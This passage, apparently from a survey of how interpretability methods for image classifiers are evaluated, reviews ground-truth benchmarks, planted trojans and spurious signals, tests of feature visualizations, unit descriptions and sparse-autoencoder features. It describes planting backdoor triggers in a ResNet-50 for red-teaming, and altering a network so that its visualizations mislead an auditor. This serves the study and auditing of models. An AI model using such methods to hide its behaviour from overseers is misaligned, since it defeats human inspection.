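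The sticker images suggest one reason for the difference. At the highest severity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some transformers still recognise the picture more often than people do. Li and colleagues think these transformers probably use the background that remains visible. If so, a network can score well under severe corruption without relying on the object's shape or texture.

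## Tests in which the right answer is known, 2019 to 2026

Li and colleagues could only suspect that transformers used the background to recognise objects covered in stickers, because nobody had controlled what those networks learned. Deletion tests have a similar problem. Some researchers avoid it by arranging the training data, the network or the image so that they know what matters to the network's output, as in the experiment with huskies and snow. They then check whether an interpretability method gives the right answer.

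Test designers can more easily guarantee that part of an image cannot affect a network's output than that it does. A network may ignore a planted cue if other cues are good enough, but it cannot use pixels that have no connection to its output. Several of these tests therefore mainly detect false positives, meaning high heatmap values on parts of the image that did not contribute to the output.

### Objects pasted on scenes

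In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects out of one collection of photographs and pasted them at random positions on scenes from another. Their data set, BAM, has ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 pairings has 1,000 images, so a dog is equally common in every scene and its presence doesn't help identify the scene.

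They trained two ResNet-50s on images of objects pasted onto scenes, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. Removing the objects raised the scene network's accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%, while the object network could only guess. Replacing the scenery with grey had the opposite effect. A good heatmap method should therefore assign much higher values to a pasted dog when explaining the object network than when explaining the scene network.

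Yang and Kim compare heatmaps with each other because a useless method that gave every pixel a zero would otherwise pass. They use three scores:

- The *model contrast score* is the average heatmap value on the object for the object network, minus the average for the scene network.
- The *input dependence rate* is the share of images in which the scene network's heatmap gives a region a lower value when a pasted object covers it than when the scenery is visible. Random regions score about 50%.
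- The *input independence rate* uses a dog-like patch, optimized so that adding it barely changes the network's output. It is the share of images in which the patch changes the region's heatmap value by less than 10%.

Grad-CAM did well on all three tests. Plain gradients did well on the second and third but poorly on the first. On the third, most other methods, including integrated gradients, gave the patch much higher values in over 80% of the images. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so a conspicuous patch can get a high value even if it has little effect. But Yang and Kim kept only positive heatmap values, so a patch whose positive and negative contributions cancelled out would also score as important.

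They also varied how informative the dog was. Removing the dog reduced accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when only bamboo forests had dogs in training, but only from 95% to 93% when every scene had them. Grad-CAM's values for the dog followed this change closely, as did those of TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. Guided backpropagation outlined the dog almost regardless of how much it mattered.

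### Making the network use the planted feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network may not use a planted feature even when that feature predicts the label. If the bamboo already identifies every bamboo forest, the network can ignore the dog. The drop from 97% to 78% shows that one of Yang and Kim's networks used the dog in at least some images, but the design does not guarantee that other networks will.

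Zhou and colleagues guarantee that a network uses a known feature by weakening the link between the original picture and its label. They take photographs of two similar bird species, keep each label with probability *r*, and otherwise switch it to the other species. They then add a feature, such as a watermark, to every picture that now has the first label. A network that does not use the watermark cannot have an expected accuracy above the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. At *r* = 0.5 the bird gives no information about the label, so a network that is nearly always right must be using the watermark.

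If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can also recognise the second class by the absence of a mark at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept heatmap values at either position.

They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these almost all of the heatmap's weight should have been inside the altered region. None of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which divides credit among pixels using a rule from game theory. On average, it put 69% of the weight inside regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random heatmap.

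### Image grids with disconnected cells

A grid of four photographs can also test whether a heatmap highlights the right region. If the top-left photograph shows a spaniel, the heatmap for "spaniel" should highlight that cell. The usual measure is the sum of the positive heatmap values in that cell divided by their sum over the whole grid, so an even spread gets 0.25. But if another cell contains a terrier, its fur may raise the network's score for "spaniel", and highlighting it would then be correct.

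Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, removed this ambiguity by changing the network. In their test, DiFull, each of the four pictures passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier. The other three pictures cannot affect that classifier's score, so any nonzero value a heatmap of the score gives them is an error. They also put pictures of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

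They made 2,000 heatmaps per method with VGG11 and ResNet-18, two convolutional networks. Gradient methods such as integrated gradients were almost perfect because a disconnected pixel has no effect on the score and therefore has a gradient of zero. Occlusion also did well. RISE did poorly because its random masks cover relevant and irrelevant pixels together, so both get some of the credit.

Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. It averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid and multiplies the channel's activations by that average at every position. Suppose a channel responds to floppy ears and there is a spaniel in both corners. The gradient comes only from the top-left spaniel, but the average applies equally to the other one. Layer-CAM, a variant that keeps each position's gradient separate, did not have this problem.

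DiFull does not test whether a heatmap highlights the right pixels *within* the correct cell, so a method that always highlighted one corner of that cell could get a perfect score. On ordinary connected grids, the gradient methods that had done so well on DiFull gave noisy heatmaps with almost as much weight outside the correct cell as inside it. They improved greatly when Rao and colleagues applied them to the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM normally works. Integrated gradients performed about as well as Grad-CAM at that layer, so some of the difference between published methods comes from how much of the network each one explains.

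### Rendered birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) used computer-rendered birds to measure how much each part of an object matters, which pasted objects and grids do not reveal. The birds share a neutral body and differ in five parts, with 4 types of beak, 3 of eyes, 6 of wings, 4 of feet and 9 of tail. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, 50 serve as species. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary. The data set has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, on which a human expert was right 97.4% of the time.

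To remove a beak, Hesse and colleagues render the scene again without it. The new image shows a beakless bird and whatever was behind the beak, with no grey square or hole. They also train the network on birds with missing parts, so such images are not new to it. The label for an incomplete bird gives equal probability to every species that has all of its remaining parts. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never turns it into another species.

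They score the importance of parts in three steps:

1. Remove each part in turn and record how far the score for the correct species falls. They use the raw score, before the final step that makes the scores add up to one.
2. Add up the heatmap values inside each part.
3. Compare the two orderings with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, and rescale the average so that it runs from 0 to 1: score = ½ + ½ × average ρ.

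Suppose removing the beak lowers the network's score most, followed by the wings, tail, eyes and feet. A heatmap that ranks the wings above the beak but gets the rest right has a ρ of 0.9 and a score of 0.95. A heatmap unrelated to the true order would score 0.5 on average.

The other two scores measure whether the heatmap finds all the relevant parts and no irrelevant ones, and whether it changes correctly when the user asks about a different species. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. BagNet had the highest overall score, perhaps because it is based on small patches, and a heatmap describes such a network unusually well. Among the methods that work with any network, integrated gradients had the best average score.

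All of the methods tended to find the important parts but could not reliably rank them by importance. The methods' relative performance also changed from one network to another, and every general-purpose method did better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50.

The "true" importance here is an estimate, because it assumes that each part contributes separately. The 50 species use only 2% of the possible combinations, so four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. If either the beak or the tail is enough for a network to identify the bird, both may count as unimportant, and a heatmap that highlights them would score badly. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and argue that most heatmaps also rely on it, since they give each feature its own value.

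### Planted triggers that people have to identify

In all of these tests, the feature that matters is already in the picture. Someone looking for an unknown fault in a network may have no such picture. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted 12 faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50 and measured how often interpretability tools helped people find them. Each trojan links a *trigger* to a wrong answer. There were four triggers of each type:

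- **Patches**, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network answer "bullfrog". The researchers blurred the edges so that the network would not simply learn to detect a sharp border.
- **Styles**, applied to the whole image by style transfer. A piggy bank in the style of jelly beans becomes a "ruler".
- **Natural objects** already in the photograph. A picture containing a fork becomes a "cicada".

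They planted each patch or style by altering and relabelling about one training image in 3,000. For natural objects, they changed only the labels, on about one image in 1,500. The patches then produced the wrong answer 92–98% of the time, the styles 82–100% and the natural objects 31–43%. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues first gave 16 heatmap tools an easy version of the task, with 100 images that already contained a patch trigger. They measured the correlation between each heatmap and the true position of the patch, in the ResNet-50 and in a VGG-19 with the same triggers. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Five other tools were modestly better than the edge detector on average, but integrated gradients was not.

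They then tested nine tools that create or select images likely to produce a given wrong answer. The tools had no access to pictures of the trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together. The table gives the share who chose correctly, averaged over the four triggers of each type.

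| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, which reconstructs triggers by optimization | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| feature visualization of the output unit (CPPN version) | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| feature-level adversaries, which alter the inner workings of an image generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| SNAFUE, which looks for natural images with similar activations | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
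| all nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Feature visualization's results depended heavily on how the researchers represented the image during optimization. The version that draws the image with a small pattern-generating network (a CPPN) scored 37%, while a version that builds it from wave patterns scored 12%, no better than guessing. Visualizing units inside the network helped no more than visualizing the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that groups of units represent a trigger together, so pictures of single units also show distracting features.

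They also tried replacing the people with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its average confidence in the correct option did not exceed 21% for any tool, so they recommend human trials for now.

### How the planted feature affects the ranking

A different tool did best on each type of trigger in the table. A benchmark with only patches would favour feature visualization, and one with only natural objects would favour feature-level adversaries. TABOR came first on styles, but its result was poor (27%) and it was among the weakest tools overall. Casper and colleagues had adjusted it for the style triggers so that its changes could cover the whole image, whereas it normally looks for something small and localized.

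Heatmaps depend even more on the type of trigger because they show only location. A smiley in one corner has a clear correct heatmap, but a style covers the whole image, so its correct heatmap would be uniformly bright and uninformative. Casper and colleagues therefore used only patches when they tested heatmaps. The result reflects even worse on the tools because patches are the type of trigger that suits them best.

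Interpretability methods can miss a feature even when it has a definite location. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three *spurious signals*, features that predict the label in the training images but have no real connection to it. The signals were a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. When a network relied on these signals, heatmaps picked out the tag and the stripes but did not reliably pick out the blur. TCAV also detected the first two but did poorly on the blur, even when the researchers tested for it explicitly.

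### Signals the user does not know about

Adebayo and colleagues were mainly interested in users who do not know which signal to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a signal to the images of one class only. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to other images and measured how often the network's answer changed to that class. They called a network *spurious* if this figure was above 85%, and *normal* if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

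They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For the tag on dog photographs, the spurious network's plain-gradient heatmaps had a similarity of 0.71 to the correct answer, a heatmap that marks only the tag. The normal network's heatmaps for the same tagged photographs scored 0.76, although that network did not rely on the tag. A user who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not have told which network relied on it.

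The other comparison used images without the signal, which may be all that a user has. For three of the four heatmap methods, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps was between 0.32 and 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps would not alert a user to the fault. By their rule of thumb, though, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean *weak* similarity, so the heatmaps did differ. But nothing in the difference indicates a missing hospital tag, and a user normally has only one of the two networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from spurious and normal networks, and suggests in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown signals.

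An experiment with 200 participants measured how much the explanations helped in practice. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, and only some of them knew about possible spurious signals. The medians for the spurious network were:

| What participants saw | Not told about signals | Told about signals |
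|---|---|---|
| predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had TCAV and knew about the signals tended to reject the spurious network. Explanations helped uninformed participants a little. Those with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal network a median rating of 4 and the spurious one a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. But a 3 is neutral, and a neutral rating would not stop a hospital from using a faulty classifier.

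This limits what the other benchmarks can show. BAM, DiFull and FunnyBirds all supply pictures containing the relevant feature and measure whether a method finds it. A method could pass all three and still be of little use to someone who has never seen a tagged X-ray. The image-making tools that Casper and colleagues tested do not need such pictures, but their participants were still given eight options that included the right answer.

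### Whether planted features resemble learned ones

The main objection to these tests is that a planted feature may be easier to find, or stranger, than one a network learns from ordinary photographs. Casper and colleagues themselves note that planting a trojan tends to create a very strong link between trigger and answer, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real fault. Their natural-object triggers had the weakest links, yet people using the best tools identified them most often. This is some evidence that a strong link is not what makes a trigger easy to find, but the answer options for natural objects were words instead of pictures, which may also have helped.

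Defenders reply that easy cases can still expose bad methods. Yang and Kim accept that success on BAM does not guarantee correct heatmaps for real images, but argue that a method that fails an easier test is likely to fail harder ones. *AttributionLab* (2023) concedes that its fully synthetic settings may look primitive, but compares them to a controlled laboratory for checking methods before use. Hesse and colleagues think their birds are worth using as long as methods do poorly on them, and also recommend tests on natural images.

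The reply works if the planted case is easier in every way that matters to the method. Guided backpropagation's failure on BAM probably carries over to ordinary photographs, because it outlined the dog whether or not the network needed it, and nothing about such photographs would prevent that. It is less clear whether Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull carries over. The ordinary versions of those networks pool the class scores from all positions, so both spaniels contribute and highlighting both would be right. Grad-CAM went wrong only after Rao and colleagues had separated the final classifiers, which they admit is not how typical networks are set up. The failure shows a flaw in Grad-CAM's arithmetic, but it does not show how often that flaw matters in practice.

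Evidence that results on planted features transfer to natural ones is limited. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 with no planted triggers and tried to reproduce nine known faults, in which pasting one natural image onto another causes a particular mistake. SNAFUE found working examples of all nine, and in most cases the images resembled those that people had found earlier. It also found new faults, such as pictures of cats that make the network classify photocopiers as printers. One tool with a moderate score on planted triggers can therefore find naturally learned faults, but Casper and colleagues did not run the other eight tools on the same task.

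The evidence for FunnyBirds is more indirect. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textured parts, which made little difference to the results. They also cite agreement with earlier work. In their tests of ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answers by matching image patches to examples from training, only 510 of 1,000 matched pairs showed the same part of the bird, and an earlier study with human participants had also found its matches unconvincing.

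None of these experiments compares how the same methods rank on planted features and on naturally learned ones. Such a comparison would need natural faults that researchers had confirmed by intervention, for example by photographing the same objects with and without the suspected cue. It would also need several kinds of fault, because the results for patches, styles and natural objects differ so much even within one network.

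## Which images an explanation of a single unit is tested on, 2020 to 2026

The units inside an ordinary network have no planted trigger against which to check a description. To describe such a unit, researchers usually run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the few that activate the unit most. If these all show dogs' heads, they call it a dog-head unit. They can also make a feature visualization by starting from random noise and gradually changing the pixels to increase the unit's activation.

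Both methods show only images that activate the unit very strongly, and both can mislead about how it responds to ordinary photographs. The top photographs may share several cues. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so the photographs can't easily show whether the unit responds to the eye alone. They can also miss things that activate the unit less strongly. A unit that responds fully to dogs and 70% as strongly to cars may have only dogs in its top nine photographs.

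An optimized image could in principle show an eye without a face. But simple optimization produces noisy images, so researchers add constraints to make them look more natural, and these constraints affect what the images show. An optimized image can also activate the unit much more than a photograph would. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images for a model that predicts people's brain activity from what they see. Their image for the brain's face area had a predicted activation of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face. They warn that the higher activation does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

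### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people can predict a unit's response to a new photograph after seeing either feature visualizations or photographs as reference images. Ten people took part, and the units were channels of Inception V1 (GoogLeNet). In each trial, the participant saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly.

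People were right 82 ± 4% of the time with feature visualizations and 92 ± 2% with photographs (± two standard errors). Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with visualizations and 91% with photographs. With a single strongly activating reference image, it was about 65% and 73%. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Channels chosen because their visualizations looked clear were slightly, but not significantly, easier than random ones.

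Photographs may have had an unfair advantage as explanations because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is usually to explain how units respond to natural images. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range. Someone who notices only that the reference images show dogs will choose a photograph of a dog over one of a bridge, without knowing which part of the dog matters.

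### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Spotting a general theme is not enough if both test images are copies of the same photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, built a test on this idea, again with Inception V1:

1. Choose a photograph that activates a unit strongly.
2. Try a square of 90 × 90 pixels at every position, filled with the average colour of the pixels it covers.
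3. Keep the copy in which the unit's activation is lowest and the copy in which it is highest.
4. Ask a person which of the two copies activates the unit more.

If the unit responds to a dog's head, the right answer is the copy with the head still visible. Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions. They were right 68 ± 4% of the time with feature visualizations as references and 60 ± 3% with no references. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualizations, and partly blurred photographs all gave 66–67%. The partly blurred photographs were blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most to the unit, but this direct hint didn't help more than the other references.

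People without references could do better than chance by following simple rules that use no information about the unit. Always choosing the copy with more of the main object visible would have been right about 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. Feature visualizations improved on these rules by only about five percentage points. Participants' carelessness is unlikely to explain the small improvement, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants.

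The ten-point lead that photographs had over visualizations in the earlier study disappeared in this one. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier task online with some of the original units, photographs were again more helpful, so the change of participants doesn't explain the new result. Most likely, knowing what kind of picture activates a unit helped in the earlier task, while the new one required knowing which part of the picture does so.

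The choice of occlusions also determines how hard the task is. The researchers compared the positions that lowered the unit's activation most and least, which made the task as easy as a square of that size allows. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies of the picture differed more in activation, so two random positions would probably have produced lower scores. The square covers about 16% of a 224 × 224 pixel picture and can hide a dog's eyes, nose and mouth together. A participant who knows that the unit responds to eyes then has no advantage over one who thinks it responds to whole faces. Feature visualizations are supposed to make this kind of distinction clear, so the test may underestimate them. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed square limits precision.

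Results also varied greatly between units. People were near chance on many, well above it on a few, and clearly below it on one in an early layer. One easy unit seemed to respond to yellow and black together, which was visible in both the reference and the test images. For one hard unit, neither set had an obvious theme. A study that tested only easy units would make every kind of reference image look better.

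### Whether the network processes visualizations like photographs

Feature visualizations may also tell people little about how a unit responds to photographs, because the network processes the two kinds of image differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that this is possible by building a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization shows a donut. They added a small classifier that tells photographs from visualizations with 99.5% accuracy. The new unit copies the network's feather unit when the input is a photograph and its donut unit when the input is a visualization. They did the same for every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

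This requires access to the network, so it matters mainly to an outside auditor who inspects a network that someone else has trained. To find out whether something similar happens in an unaltered network, Geirhos and colleagues took visualizations of Inception V1's last-layer units, each of which stands for a known class. They compared the activations in every earlier layer using rank correlation:

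normalized similarity = (*V* − *D*) / (*S* − *D*)

Here *V* is the average correlation between a class's visualization and photographs of that class, *S* is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and *D* is that between photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means that a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and a value of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

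The value was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may have different edges and colours from a photograph, but they expected more similarity in the middle layers, where other researchers have found units for object parts. They conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

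That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The correlation gives equal weight to every unit in a layer, including those that respond to the background, such as a sofa behind a cat. A visualization might activate the few units that matter for "cat" in the normal way and still have a low correlation overall. Even so, given the result of this check, it is risky to assume that whatever produces a high activation in a visualization also does so in a photograph.

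Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the images with a unit's highest and lowest activations are of very little use for predicting its activations on other images. Suppose that two units both have their highest activation, 1, for image A and their lowest, 0, for image B. For nearly all other images, the first unit has an activation of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Perfect feature visualizations would be identical for the two units. Without further knowledge, the safest prediction for a new image is 0.5, halfway between the extremes, and it can be wrong by almost 0.5. The proof covers neural networks in general and even much simpler functions.

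But it concerns what researchers can guarantee. The units in trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and people in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues were right 82% of the time with visualizations. A few top photographs give no guarantee either. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations together with photographs, and using them to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

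### One network, two collections of photographs

A verbal description also depends on the *probe dataset*, the labelled images that a method uses to match units to concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured this with a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. They used the overlap method of Bau and colleagues to label 123 of its units twice, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from the Pascal dataset. Sixty units got very different labels. For example, unit 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

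When Ramaswamy and colleagues checked units against the label from the other collection, the overlap was usually below 0.04, the method's threshold for a match. This suggests that most of the units do not respond to both concepts, such as pool tables and horses. Weak matches probably account for some of the disagreement between labels. For example, unit 257 was labeled "tent" on ADE20k with an overlap of only 0.042, and "bus" on Pascal with 0.279.

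They found the same dependence in TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activation space. For 32 concepts, they compared the direction learned from ADE20k with the one learned from Pascal. Each direction was fairly good at detecting its concept, but the average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They suspect this is because the datasets contain different mixes of images, since dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training images. This makes a description more relevant to the network's usual inputs, but it may still fail on other kinds of images.

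### Testing a description on generated images

A free-form description such as "submarine at night" may not match any labelled collection, so *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator to create images from the description. It compares the unit's activations for these images with its activations for a control set of ordinary photographs, using two scores. The *AUC* is the share of pairs of one generated and one control image in which the generated image activates the unit more, so 0.5 is chance. The *mean activation difference* is the difference between the average activations for the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

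They first tested the method on last-layer units, for which the right description is the class name. The correct names averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in all four networks, and random names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. They then compared three description methods on the second-to-last layers of six networks. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT scored 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. INVERT has an advantage here because it also chooses its labels by AUC. They tried a fourth method, FALCON, on the layers of a ResNet-18, and it scored near chance, as MILAN did.

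MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas", which are hard for an image generator to draw, so a low score may reflect a failure of the generator. Kopf and colleagues argue that a vague description is also of little use to people. Their check with class names doesn't rule out generator failure on vague descriptions, because ImageNet classes are mostly concrete objects that are easy to draw.

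Oikarinen and colleagues found that even with a perfect generator, a description can get a nearly perfect score when it covers only some of what a unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to all cats and the description is "black cat", which leaves out most cats. Every generated black cat will activate the unit strongly. If one control photograph in 1,000 shows a cat, the AUC will be at least 0.999, even if those photographs activate the unit more than the generated images do.

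They turned this into two tests of the scores themselves. The *missing-labels test* starts with a correct description and removes the concept label from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates too narrow a description. The *extra-labels test* adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, which imitates too broad a description. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. In the missing-labels test, correlation fell for 99% of units, but the mean activation difference fell for only 60% and the form of AUC used in CoSy for only 53%.

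Conversely, checking a description only against a unit's top images doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad, such as "animal" for the pet unit described earlier. Adding a few random images doesn't help much if the unit is rarely active. For example, in a collection of 10,000 images, a description might fit all ten that activate a unit and ten others. A random sample of ten images would include one of those others only about 1% of the time, so the description would usually look perfect. When Oikarinen and colleagues combined 25 top images with 25 random ones, correlation no longer passed the extra-labels test.

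Passing both tests doesn't prove that a score is reliable, but correlation was also best at separating right descriptions from wrong ones on units with known concepts. It reached 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for CoSy's AUC and 0.70 for the mean activation difference. Researchers still use CoSy. *LINE* (2026) uses it to evaluate a method that generates images of candidate concepts, so it both produces and tests the descriptions with similar images.

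### Sparse-autoencoder features

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes any short description of them incomplete. Many researchers now describe the features of a *sparse autoencoder* instead. This is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input. If *h* is the original activations, *z* the longer list and *ĥ* the activations reconstructed from it, training minimizes:

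‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes large or numerous nonzero values in *z*. Each position in *z* is a feature, which ideally stands for one visual property.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such features as hypotheses that researchers still have to test. But researchers often name features from their top images, as they do with units, so cues that occur together are still hard to separate. For example, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) associates one feature with white throats and black eyes because the feature's top images share both.

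Vision transformers add another complication because their attention layers mix information between patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied features of the image-text model CLIP. One feature, which they called "despair", was most active at a patch of background floor. When they traced the activation back to the image, it appeared to come from spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture.

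Han and colleagues ran insertion tests that started from a blank image. A feature's activation recovered faster when they first inserted the patches that the tracing ranked highest than when they first inserted the patches where the feature was most active. They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. In layer 22, about 14 of the 100 were most active outside the image region that caused the activation, while such features were rare in the early layers. They acknowledge that these counts depend on personal judgement. The nearly blank images in the insertion tests are also out of distribution for CLIP.

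In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) again asked which of two photographs has the higher activation, but used much more similar pairs. They sampled 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features and chose five pairs of photographs for each. The vision model represented the two photographs in a pair almost identically, but the feature's activation differed strongly between them. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, answered in place of human participants.

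They also tried a new kind of reference image. To change feature *k* at one patch, they add a multiple of the feature's direction *w*ₖ to the patch's activations:

*h*′ = *h* + (γ − 1)*z*ₖ*w*ₖ

Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, a smaller value weakens the feature, and a larger value strengthens it. A decoder then turns the altered activations back into a picture, which might show a bird with sparser or denser markings. The table gives the share of correct answers for the vision model DINOv3; guessing would give 50%. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs.

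| Information about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verbal description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| top images and altered pictures | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| top images and images with low activation | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| all three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

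Images with low activation helped more than the altered images on every dataset. Borowski and colleagues likewise found that people do better when they see low-activation images. The altered images raised accuracy by one or two points on birds and cars but lowered it on ImageNet. With another vision model, SigLIP 2, they helped slightly on ImageNet too. Verbal descriptions did worst on birds and cars, where a feature may represent a detail that is hard to put into words.

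Gu and colleagues excluded features that were active on more than 0.1% of images or had more than 20% of their activation on the background. The benchmark therefore covers rare properties of the main object and can't show how well these explanations would work for features that respond to the background, such as snow or grass.

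## Choosing images on which rival accounts disagree, 2020 to 2026

Gu and colleagues made their test harder by pairing photographs that a vision model represents almost identically. Researchers can also look for images on which rival accounts predict different responses. These accounts may be two explanations of one network, or two networks proposed as models of human vision. Most of the methods come from work comparing networks with people, but the same reasoning applies to explanations.

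### How much one answer can reveal

Suppose that two models are equally likely to be right, and a person will say whether a picture shows a dog. One model predicts "yes" with probability *p*₁ and the other with probability *p*₂. On average, the answer provides this much information about which model is right, in bits:

expected gain = *H*((*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2) − [*H*(*p*₁) + *H*(*p*₂)]/2, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

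*H* measures uncertainty about a yes/no answer, from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 when yes and no are equally likely. The formula takes the uncertainty about the answer when the right model is unknown and subtracts the average uncertainty that would remain if it were known.

| Predictions of "yes" | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty remaining | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 bits |
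| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |

If two models predict a "yes" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a single "yes" raises the probability that the first model is right from 50% to 90%. With predictions of 0.7 and 0.5, it rises only to 58%. When both models predict 0.9, no number of answers can help to choose between them. This calculation assumes that one of the two models is right. A picture on which they agree can still expose a mistake they share, as it would if both predicted 0.9 and most people said "no".

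Ordinary test photographs are often close to the top row, because well-trained networks mostly give the same correct answers. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) imagine a network that has learned to tell pets from wild animals by the type of camera used, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. This network would agree with one that recognises the animals on any new photographs from the same sources, so adding more of them would not distinguish the two networks. Adding corruptions to a fixed suite of correlated tests similarly provides little new information.

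### Maximum differentiation

In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) proposed making images specifically to distinguish between two models. Their method changes an image so that one model's output rises or falls as far as possible while the other's stays the same. It then swaps the models' roles, and people compare the resulting images.

They illustrate it with the contrast between a bright square and a darker background. In one model, perceived contrast depends on the difference in brightness, and in the other, it depends on that difference divided by the background's brightness. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100, and the starting picture has a square of brightness 40 on a background of brightness 20.

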